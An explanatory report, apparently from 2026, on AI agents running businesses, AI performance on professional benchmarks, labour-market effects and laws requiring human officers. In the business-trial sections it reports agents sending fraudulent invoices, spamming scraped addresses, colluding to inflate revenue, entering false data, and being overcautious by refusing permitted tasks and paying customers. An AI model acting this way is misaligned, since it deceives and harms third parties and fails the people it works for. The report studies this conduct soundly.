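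In mid-April, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona. Many Swedish suppliers asked for BankID, a digital proof of identity that an AI can't hold. Mona therefore signed a three-year fixed-price electricity contract with a supplier that didn't ask for it, instead of looking for the cheapest supplier. The obstacle was Mona's lack of ID, not a lack of intelligence, and a person with a BankID could have removed it in minutes.

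The company's four AI-run radio stations show how an agent can stray from its assigned goal. Each started with $20 for music and an instruction to make a profit. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *Patru modele AI și-au făcut propriile posturi de radio* that the stations had earned a few hundred dollars between them after about five months. Claude, which ran one of the stations, drifted into talking about trade unions and work-life balance, and at one point told listeners that the show didn't need to continue.

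### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

*Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, is Andon Labs' largest comparison of models in real trade. Three leading models each started five businesses on Pion, the company's platform for autonomous companies, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the conditions. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and the ability to start more agents. The models couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026.

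| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total. Astra came first because it spent the least. An entrant that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is a poor measure of business ability. Andon Labs remarks that Astra had worked out that doing nothing was the best financial strategy, though 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that it did so more from pessimism than from data. Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly.

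Fable 5.2 was the only model that sold steadily. Its sales came to $698, mainly from same-day funeral programmes and reports that builders need as proof that they meet energy codes. Its five businesses lost $1,013, so they must have spent about $1,700. Every sale came through Google adverts, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on them bought something, compared with about 4% for typical advertisers, according to Faisal. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640 and cut the combined loss to roughly $70, before the cost of filling the extra orders. This gives some support to Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business.

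The advertising rate is the trial's only human benchmark. No human founders ran shops under the same rules, and most would probably have lost money too, since few new businesses make a profit in their first three days. The numbers are also so small that Gemini's only sale, for $128, cut its average loss from $282 to $256.

These accounts leave out compute, which can cost more than everything else. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had a computer, $300 and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing and spent about $360 on purchases. Running them cost another $2,800, an average of $400 per model, which is more than the $300 each was given. The cost was this high even though almost every agent was inactive most of the time.

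The agents that did work caused trouble. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, then sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and closed the accounts. MMM-Bench banned cold outreach from the start, which ruled out most of this behaviour, and the misconduct there was milder. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to enter a false one.

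### Many copies of one model

A large firm run by AI would need many agents, and Patel's vision of an automated Google relies on thousands of copies working together. Copies of one model may share its faults as well as its skills. In CoffeeBench, two copies of GPT-6 Astra agreed to inflate their revenue in every run, while Sonnet 5.5 refused the same kind of offer. Those copies ran rival firms, but a company staffed by a single model might likewise have no agent that objects. Mixing models would not guarantee an objection, since Kimi K3.1 Pro also accepted every time.

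Human organisations often make one person answerable for safety, and an AI-run firm could give one of its agents the same job. But the title alone may not be enough. The newspaper's kiosk went broke even though it had an AI chief executive above its AI shopkeeper.

### From a new shop to an established institution

Running a new shop is in one way a harder test for an AI than running an established insurer. The shop starts with no customers, and in MMM-Bench it had three days to find some through paid advertising. Most of the insurer's customers renew and its staff know their work, so an AI chief executive that changed very little might do well for a long time.

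In other ways the shop is much easier. It has no old commitments, no regulator to answer to and no staff with grievances, and mistakes that take years to show up don't affect the score. Mona's electricity contract would count as a success in a 77-hour trial because the café had power, but nobody will know whether it was a bad deal until prices have moved for a year or two.

Of the simulations, EnterpriseArena most resembles running an established institution, because the model takes over a lender that already has borrowers and revenue. It is also the only one with human players, who did far better than the models. The models were not in the habit of checking the accounts every month, which good employers teach junior staff to do. That seems easier to fix than poor strategy, because instructions or software could require an agent to close the books.

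Reliability matters more for an established company than for a new one. Claude Fable 5 made $12.6 million in its best run of CEO-Bench and went bankrupt in one run out of three. A bank's shareholders would not accept that risk, but someone who starts small companies might. At Fable 5.2's average loss of $203, an investor could try 100 shops for about $20,000, plus compute, and keep the ones that worked. This suggests that AI-run firms could start as low-cost new companies well before any board hands an existing company to an AI. These new rivals would then bring the price competition Drago and Laine describe to firms that still have staff.

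Small shops also make AI look too expensive, because a decision about an advert takes about as much compute for a shop with $1,000 as for a company with $20 million of sales. Each of Bottleneck Labs' agents used $400 in three days, which would come to about $49,000 a year. A shop that sells nothing can't afford that, but it is less than the cost of the cheapest junior in Drago and Laine's example and far less than that of a chief executive.

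Skyfall AI planned a trial that would address several of these problems. It intended to buy an existing firm and put an AI chief executive in charge, so the trial would start with customers, staff and past results to compare with. The plan shows the company's confidence but isn't evidence of what AI can do.

### How fast the results improve

Some newer models finish with far more money than earlier versions. In CEO-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ended its best run with $33,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ended with $71,000, Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million and Fable 5 with $12.6 million. Each figure is the best of three attempts, so luck may explain part of the gains. Another part comes from holding on to money, since GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million at one point before losing nearly all of it.

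In Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra made 61% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Three more gains of that size would bring earnings above Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy. But progress on this benchmark is very uneven. Claude Opus 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.7, and Fable 5.2 came 12th, although it is one of the strongest models on most other tasks.

General ability is an unreliable guide to business results in the other tests too. In EnterpriseArena, Qwen3.5-9B scored almost five times as much as a version with more than 40 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. In CoffeeBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned nearly three times as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Progress in coding or mathematics is therefore a shaky basis for predicting when AI will be able to run a company, and such predictions could be too early or too late. A model might already be good enough but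 be held back by caution or by its instructions. Chen and colleagues found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in CEO-Bench when they ran inside the coding tools their makers sell.

### Results that would count for each view

Profit in a new shop wouldn't settle how far up an organisation AI will replace people. Executives' salaries are too small a part of a company's costs to justify replacing them just to save money, so AI has to run the company better than they do. A stronger test would compare similar companies over several years, some with human executives, some with AI executives and some with AI executives whose large decisions need a person's approval. If the companies run by AI alone did best after the cost of compute, that would be strong evidence for Drago and Laine's last two stages.

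If the companies with human approval did best, that would be stronger evidence than any current benchmark can provide for the view that people will keep checking and deciding. Existing trials could supply some of the evidence if they recorded every human intervention and its value. Someone at Andon Labs noticed the pea-sized logo, and someone dealt with Astra's 21 requests for help. Such interventions might be worth more than the shop's rent or almost nothing. If checking is to provide lasting work, the number of interventions per dollar of sales should stay roughly level as models improve. A steady fall would count against that view.

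Restrepo's view requires only that enough compute can eventually do the same work as human managers, even if AI manages no better than they do and costs more. The relevant measurement is how results change as a model uses more compute on the same business. CoffeeBench provides a rough version of this measurement, because Sugiura and colleagues ran each model at its highest and lowest reasoning-effort settings. Six of the eight models earned less at the lowest setting, and the profits of the two leaders fell the most, as Restrepo would expect. The other two, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, earned more, though their results varied widely. If profits stopped rising well below those of good human managers, however much compute the models used, management would look like one of the tasks that keep growth dependent on people in Jones and Tonetti's model.

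## How much professional and managerial work is already moving to AI

An AI system that loses money running a shop could still do much of the work inside a bank or a law firm. Researchers look for signs that professional work is moving to AI in three ways. They test whether AI can complete a professional task as well as a person, ask how many people and companies use it, and count jobs. A high test score doesn't mean that any company uses the system, and a company whose staff all use AI may employ as many people as before.

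In late 2026, AI does well on office tasks that come with all the information it needs, but much worse when it has to find that information itself. About half of American employees use it at work at least occasionally. The clearest sign of job loss is among people in their early twenties, but economists dispute how much of that loss AI caused.

### Office tasks with the facts supplied

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), the best-known test of AI on professional work, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. People in those occupations earn a combined $3 trillion a year. Experts wrote 1,320 tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average. In one, an account manager prepares a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. In another, a supervisor at a detective agency turns two field reports into a file on an insurance claim. According to Epoch AI, an expert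 compares unlabeled work from the AI and a professional, then picks the better one or calls a tie.

Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the best score in February 2026 on a benchmark comparing AI work with professionals' work was 74%. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of cases and called a tie in another 14%. Much stronger models have come out since, and OpenAI now runs a follow-up internally with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on the follow-up than the previous Astra, but employers can't tell from that gain how close either model is to a professional.

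Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written tasks to AI developers, checked whether high scores carry over to new tasks of the same kind. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on Mercor's new ones. Claude Fable 5 fell less, from 78.6% to 65.3%, which moved it from last to first among Mercor's five leaders. Some models may have done well on the public tasks partly because they had trained on them or on something very similar. Mercor's tasks may also be harder, but that alone would probably have lowered all five scores by similar amounts. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that developers need new tasks.

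GDPval also leaves out much of what fills a working day. Brand and Burnham point out that each task comes with everything the worker needs and nothing else. The AI can't ask the client what she meant, gets no feedback, and doesn't have to know the company's policies. About 5% of the tasks ask for a forecast of a period that has since passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score would mean that people do these jobs differently, with more delegating and checking, not that the jobs disappear.

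### Finding the facts among 2,000 files

AI models score much lower when they have to find the relevant facts themselves. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in 11 fields that they expect to bring AI companies the most revenue, including finance, law and chip design. The best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored 0% in both finance and law. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes one of the finance tasks, in which a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million and the model must search roughly 2,000 files for the facts it needs, as a junior associate would.

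Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives a similar result for tax work. Its 50 assignments come with 1,789 files, and some require the AI to notice an issue the client overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts.

The pass mark explains part of the gap between these tests and GDPval. Surge AI counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets at least 95% of the marking criteria. A model that met 90% of the criteria on every assignment would score zero, though an accountant might find its drafts very useful. A strict pass mark is reasonable for tax returns, because a client can't file one that is only partly correct. The strict mark also means a small improvement in the models could cause a sudden jump in the score.

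Epoch AI gives partial credit, so its scores measure how much of the work the models got right. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks in the October test, in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and the study of AI data centres. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new hire, and it got one attempt without help. Hong and colleagues stress that even at the top score of 65%, a manager would have rejected every one of these pieces or sent it back for revision.

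Hong's hand-graded results from November were more uneven. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points above the best models a month earlier, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre to the standard of a contractor but not of an employee. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is a problem for any firm that hopes to use AI to check AI work.

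OpenAI's own comparisons rank the two leading models in the opposite order. IBTimes UK reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, at about 5% of the cost. Astra also led GDPx by late November, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). An employer deciding whether AI can do a particular job will learn more from trying it on that job than from either ranking.

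### Freelance projects and what they cost

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 finished projects that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected them from experienced freelancers on the website Upwork. Brand and Burnham put the average project at 29 hours and $600. One freelancer built a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five short animations, and another arranged "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. The AI receives the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

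When the index came out in 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later. Part of the gain came from more time and better tools. Agents originally had an hour per project and little relevant software, whereas Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised its drafts.

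The budgets allow a rough comparison with human pay. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. At that limit, each success would cost about $950, because roughly five out of six attempts fail, and the client would still need somebody to find the good ones. A freelancer charged $600. Fable 5 would cost less than that per success if its success rate passed 25%, and another gain as large as the last would be enough to pass that rate.

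Judging the results takes skill too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with people about older models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to catch this, and AI agents are still weak at operating such software.

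The index's projects favour visual and audio work, which is difficult for AI, so the index probably understates what AI could do for a law firm. GDPval overstates it. The table gives the best result on each test, but the results are from different dates and the scores measure different things.

| Test | What the AI receives | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Only the relevant facts | 74% as good as a professional's work or better (February 2026) |
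| Remote Labor Index | The client's brief and files | 15.8% as good or better (mid-2026) |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | A new hire's background | 82% of criteria met (November 2026) |
| GDPx | A simulated workplace | 12% (early November 2026) |
| DAYJOB: Tax | 1,789 client files | 10.8% of attempts passed (autumn 2026) |

The index also gives reason to doubt forecasts that extrapolate from the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR's time horizons rest on the assumption that jobs which take people longer are harder for AI. In the freelance projects, AI's success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the time people needed increased. Current models finish some long jobs in minutes, such as digital art, and fail at some that a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down music by ear. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff work with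 AI and finds that the length of real tasks it completes has grown much more slowly than well-known forecasts implied. He has little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail.

### Who uses it

Surveys of AI use give very different answers depending on whether they count firms or people. In the Census Bureau's survey of American businesses, 25% used AI in late 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. The survey counts each business once, whether it is a bank with 100,000 staff or a bakery with two. Since most businesses are tiny, the share of people who work somewhere that uses AI must be well above a quarter.

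Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees surveyed used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. The survey doesn't measure how much work has moved to AI, since the 53% includes both people who had a chatbot reword three emails in a year and programmers who delegate most of their code.

Profits are an indirect check on how much work has moved to AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. The gains may be small, or competition may have passed them on to customers. Cost also limits use. Kan and colleagues say Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. Firms may therefore not replace people as soon as the software is good enough.

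### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most influential evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used the payroll company ADP's monthly records on millions of American workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 6% among people aged 22 to 25 but rose by 6% to 9% among older workers. Young software developers did worst, with employment almost 20% below its peak.

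The main comparison was between the occupations most and least exposed to AI, for workers of the same age at the same company in the same month. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed. If a company's least exposed young staff had grown from 100 to 105, for example, its most exposed would have fallen from 100 to about 91. Pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and young workers did better where people use it to learn or to improve their own work.

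There are other possible causes. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, and advertisements for software jobs were already falling when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. From 2022, a tax rule also required American companies to spread the deduction for software development over five years, which made developers more expensive to employ.

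Comparing workers within the same firm accounts for much of the effect of higher interest rates, which hurt the whole company, but not all of it. When borrowing is expensive, a company may cut the people who build future products and keep those who serve today's customers, and the first group includes more programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out technology firms and computing jobs, which is their best answer to the point about over-hiring. The timing is harder for them to explain, because the chatbots of early 2023 could do little of a junior developer's work unaided. AI is therefore an unlikely cause of the earliest losses, though a more plausible cause of the later ones.

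In a second study, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini followed 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for staff to build AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors rather than dismissed more, while their senior employment kept rising. This closely matches the first stage of Drago and Laine's pyramid replacement. But a firm that advertises for such staff is probably reorganising anyway, and might have cut junior hiring without AI.

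In 2025, researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab compared how fast the mix of occupations in the American workforce had changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed after personal computers and the internet arrived. The recent change was only slightly faster, and it had begun before ChatGPT. Their method would detect a general upheaval but not job losses confined to one age group in a few occupations.

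### Why Denmark found almost nothing

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, lawyers, software developers and journalists, and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers didn't. Encouragement raised the share of workers who used chatbots from 47% to 83%.

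Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time. That is far less than one would expect from experiments on single tasks, because most jobs include many things a chatbot can't speed up. Only 3% to 7% of the gain reached workers as higher pay.

The Danish and American findings are compatible. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation and their employment falls by 13%, total employment in the occupation falls by about 1%, which is near the limit of what the Danish study could detect. A study of employed people's wages is also weak evidence about graduates who never got a first job. The Danish data end in 2024, when most users had a chatbot and very few had an agent that could work alone for hours, so they are weak evidence about agents too. The study is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on established workers in the first two years of chatbot use.

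### Accountants, lawyers and managers

*Human + AI in Accounting* (Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, 2025), which combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 firms, found that accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. If the whole 55% were due to AI, a firm with a fixed list of clients would need about a third fewer accountants. Part of it may reflect which accountants choose to use AI. Cheaper bookkeeping might also attract small businesses that now do their own books, in which case the firm would keep its staff and grow.

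New lawyers have shown no sign of trouble finding work so far. The National Association for Law Placement found that 93.4% of 2024 American law graduates had jobs ten months after graduating, the highest share it had recorded. But large law firms choose their recruits about two years ahead, so the figure partly reflects decisions they made in 2022. A cut in trainee places in 2026 would not affect the figure until about 2028.

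AI's effect is hardest to measure among managers, because companies often cut them for reasons unrelated to AI. In October 2025 Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, and its message to staff mentioned the transforming power of AI. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, "not right now", and that the company had built up too many layers. Such statements are poor evidence either way, because executives may credit AI to please shareholders or play it down to calm employees.

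### Radiology since 2016

In 2016, Hinton advised that we stop training radiologists because he predicted that software would read scans better than people within five years. He was partly right about the software. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology. In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues with about 180 radiologists, an AI system read chest X-rays more accurately than most of the participants.

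Hospitals have kept hiring radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, told The New York Times in 2025 that it had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* (2025) that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists' average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so the real increase in pay was closer to 10%.

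Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and to patients, and teaching. If AI halved the reading time, a hospital would need 18% fewer radiologists for the same number of patients. If the number of scans then grew by 4% a year, and the other work grew with it, the hospital would need its original number of radiologists again in about five years. If AI did all the reading, this would take about 11 years. Growth on this scale happened in the 2000s, when American hospitals replaced film with digital images. Radiologists worked much faster, and doctors ordered far more scans.

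Dividing work between doctors and AI has also proved difficult. In Agarwal's experiment, giving radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though those predictions were better than most of their own. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own, although both were based on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that hospitals would usually do best to give a case either to the AI or to a person, and seldom to a person with AI help. This is evidence against the expectation that people will keep professional jobs by checking AI's work.

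In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this system or to one in which AI sorted the scans and only one radiologist read those with low risk scores. The AI-supported system needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Nobody was excluded as a result, because Sweden, like much of Europe, is short of radiologists. In a profession with too many members, the same reduction in work could have eliminated many jobs.

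Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The case is less reassuring for other professions. Radiologists benefited from a growing, ageing population of patients and from insurers and regulators who still expect a doctor to take responsibility for the diagnosis, while a junior analyst who builds spreadsheets has neither advantage. For most of the decade, the software could also do only one narrow task at a time, such as spotting pneumonia, whereas current models can also draft the report and read the patient's history.

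### What happens to people in their thirties

Payroll records can't show whether a bank's lending director has begun to approve whatever an AI system recommends, because her title and salary stay the same. Age is also only a rough proxy for rank, and each company has too few top executives for surveys to reveal much about them. The rise in senior employment at firms that adopt AI could mean that AI makes experienced people more valuable, or equally that it has so far replaced only junior workers.

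Employment among workers in their early twenties can't distinguish the first view from the third, because both predict that juniors will lose out. Employment among people in their thirties is more informative. If AI replaces juniors first and then more senior staff, employment in exposed occupations should start to fall among those aged 26 to 30 and then among those over 30, in the same firms that have already lost their juniors. If experienced people keep the work of checking and deciding, their numbers should hold and the gap between their pay and a beginner's should widen. A widening gap would not be proof by itself, since a firm that has stopped training juniors will also pay more for experienced staff as its seniors retire.

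The labour share of income is the best test of Restrepo's view, because employment and pay could hold up in every age group even if he is right. That share was already falling before AI agents existed, so only a fall well beyond the old trend, concentrated in industries that use a great deal of compute, would be strong evidence for his view.

A fall in interest rates would help show whether AI or expensive borrowing is the main cause of the loss of junior jobs. If hiring recovers in general and firms take on young accountants and programmers at the old rate, AI was probably a minor cause. If firms expand but leave junior posts empty, the evidence that AI is the main cause will be much stronger, and a shortage of people able to check its work will be about ten years away.

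## Which offices must by law be held by a person

Radiologists kept their work partly because regulators and insurers still expect a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis. Some laws require a person more directly. Directors of Delaware corporations must be human, most countries let only licensed professionals prescribe certain drugs, and European law entitles people to human involvement in some decisions about them. These laws cover few posts, and most require a person to hold the office but not to do much of the work.

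### Directors and officers

About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are registered in Delaware. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a board of directors in charge of each corporation and requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. One director is enough, so a corporation with 10,000 AI agents and a single human director would meet the requirement. That director can approve decisions by email without a meeting.

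Delaware doesn't require officers, such as the chief executive and the head of finance, to be natural persons, but Nevada does, as National Law Review points out. California's code defines "person" as including companies, and courts usually read "includes" as widening a definition, so an AI president might be possible there. But an AI system isn't a legal person of any kind, so a company the AI controls would probably have to hold the title.

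In Britain, the *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one director to be a natural person and lets companies or firms fill the other seats. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015, with narrow exceptions, but governments have not brought it into force, according to Burness Paull's *Appointing and resigning company directors*. A British company could therefore have one human director and fill its other seats with AI-run companies. Each of those companies would need a human director too, but the same person could serve on all the boards.

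The usual reason for requiring a person is accountability. Directors owe their company care and loyalty, and shareholders can sue a director who breaches these duties. An AI system has no money of its own to pay damages, and banning it from office achieves little if its owner can run another copy. *Beyond Human Oversight* (Daeenabi, 2025) argues that the standard justifications fail and that companies should be free to appoint AI directors. Human directors do face less financial risk than the law suggests. Bernard Black and colleagues found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies paid damages or legal costs themselves. Insurance or the company usually pays. But people also care about their reputations, and shareholders can question a human director under oath about why she approved a deal.

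The law also limits what directors can delegate. In Delaware, a committee of directors can't change the company's bylaws or approve a merger that needs a shareholder vote, so the full board has to act. Business Law Today warns boards not to delegate their essential management functions and rely solely on AI. It also describes a venture capital firm that claimed in 2014 to have appointed a program called Vital to its board. Vital had no vote and served as an adviser, analysing research on drugs for age-related diseases. British directors must exercise independent judgment, but they can take advice from software.

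Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on officers and employees, or on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) examines how this protection applies to AI. The statute refers to an expert as a "person", so a director who acts directly on an AI forecast may have a weaker defence than one who acts on the same forecast after the finance chief has presented it. This gives a board a reason to keep a human finance chief, even if she presents the AI's forecasts unchanged.

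### A company with no members

The rule about directors applies to corporations. Many private businesses are instead limited liability companies (LLCs), whose owners, called members, set most of the rules in an operating agreement. An LLC needs no board, and another company can manage it. One person can therefore own an LLC and have software run it without any human director, officer or employee.

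The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that the owner can leave too. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. She transfers the system, and any rights over it, to the LLC.
4. She resigns as a member.

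The software could then own property, sign contracts and sue through the LLC, although it still wouldn't be a legal person itself. Bayern suggests it might, for example, run an online broker for computing services.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written a series of replies to Bayern, thinks courts would refuse to let the LLC continue after the last member left. New York, for instance, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern answers that the definition applies only where the context allows, and that the same statute describes situations in which an LLC survives without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members. A model law that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads it as letting the operating agreement change that period. Even after dissolution, the LLC still has to sell its assets and pay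 its debts, which can take years.

Bayern also suggests a way around the objection, in which the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then resigns from both. Each LLC would then have a member on paper, though no person would be a member of either. He adds that the arrangement might need to work in only one state, since other states generally accept the internal rules of a company formed elsewhere.

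His reading of the statutes is careful, but legislators allowed memberless LLCs mainly so that lawyers could set up companies and keep them ready for a buyer. A judge who saw an AI-controlled company cause serious harm might well decide that legislators never meant to allow such a company. It would also lose any lawsuit by default if it didn't hire a lawyer, and it would face the kind of identity check that stopped Andon Labs' café agent from using some Swedish suppliers.

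Bayern's critics are mainly worried that he is right. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over people because a company's identity can conceal the algorithm running it. He doubts that any government could stop them, because American states often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to a more permissive state.

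In ordinary business, few founders would leave their own companies, because they would give up the profits. An AI-run firm is more commonly an LLC with a human owner and no other people. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee proposes allowing AI managers in private firms that are not corporations and barring them from corporations. Listed companies would then keep human boards, while much of the private economy would not need human managers.

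### Law firms with few lawyers

Professional licences exist because clients can't easily judge a lawyer's or a doctor's work before relying on it. A licence shows that somebody tested the holder, and a regulator can revoke it. England has gone furthest in licensing firms where software does most of the work.

In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised its first purely AI-based firm, Garfield.Law. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its system takes a step only if the client approves it, and it can't propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

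The AI law firm Garfield had its first win in court in June 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026). A freelancer who had done human resources work for a hospitality business recovered £7,000 at Wandsworth County Court. She used Garfield to write her letters and prepare her claim, but it instructed a human barrister to represent her in court (The Lawyer Portal, 2026).

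Garfield's lawyers also check documents that its language model drafts. Its co-founder, Philip Young, says in *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) that they rarely need to change anything, and that the human in the loop may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He has a commercial interest in saying so. A low correction rate could mean that the drafts are good or that the lawyers have stopped reading closely. Garfield could tell which only by planting errors in some drafts.

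LawFairy, a newer English firm, assesses more than 70 immigration and nationality routes for a fixed £149. Thomas says it works entirely through AI, but Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, reports that it applies the law through fixed rules and uses generative AI only to support the interface. In its first completed consumer case, a Swiss man had discovered that his adviser had prepared his visa application in the wrong category. LawFairy's assessment identified the right category and explained why. A human solicitor then found further problems and took the corrected application through to approval. Through its referral panel of 12 law firms, LawFairy sends lawyers some clients who might never have paid for a first opinion.

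No other jurisdiction had followed the SRA by April 2026, according to Thomas, and India bars non-lawyers from owning law firms. The SRA has since become stricter about the misuse of AI. It received 42 reports of possible misuse in the year to July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Issues A Warning Notice On The Misuse Of AI*, and reminded solicitors that AI has no legal personality and that they remain responsible for their work. This responsibility keeps a solicitor in every firm but doesn't limit how many claims one solicitor may answer for.

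### Prescriptions without a prescriber

Utah has gone further than England by suspending the licensing rule itself. A 2024 law lets the state's AI office and licensing division sign agreements not to enforce certain rules against a company testing an AI service. The agreements replace the licence with supervision that decreases in stages.

| Pilot | What the AI does | Review at the start | Review later |
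|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs | A doctor approves the first 250 decisions in each drug category | Spot checks |
| Nolla Health | Writes new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels | A doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients, then reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they go out | At least 10% each month |
| August AI | Renews prescriptions for stable adults | A licensed prescriber approves refills | Review after the refill |
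| Expect Fitness | Plans pelvic floor exercises | A physical therapist reviews plans | Less review, if regulators agree in writing |

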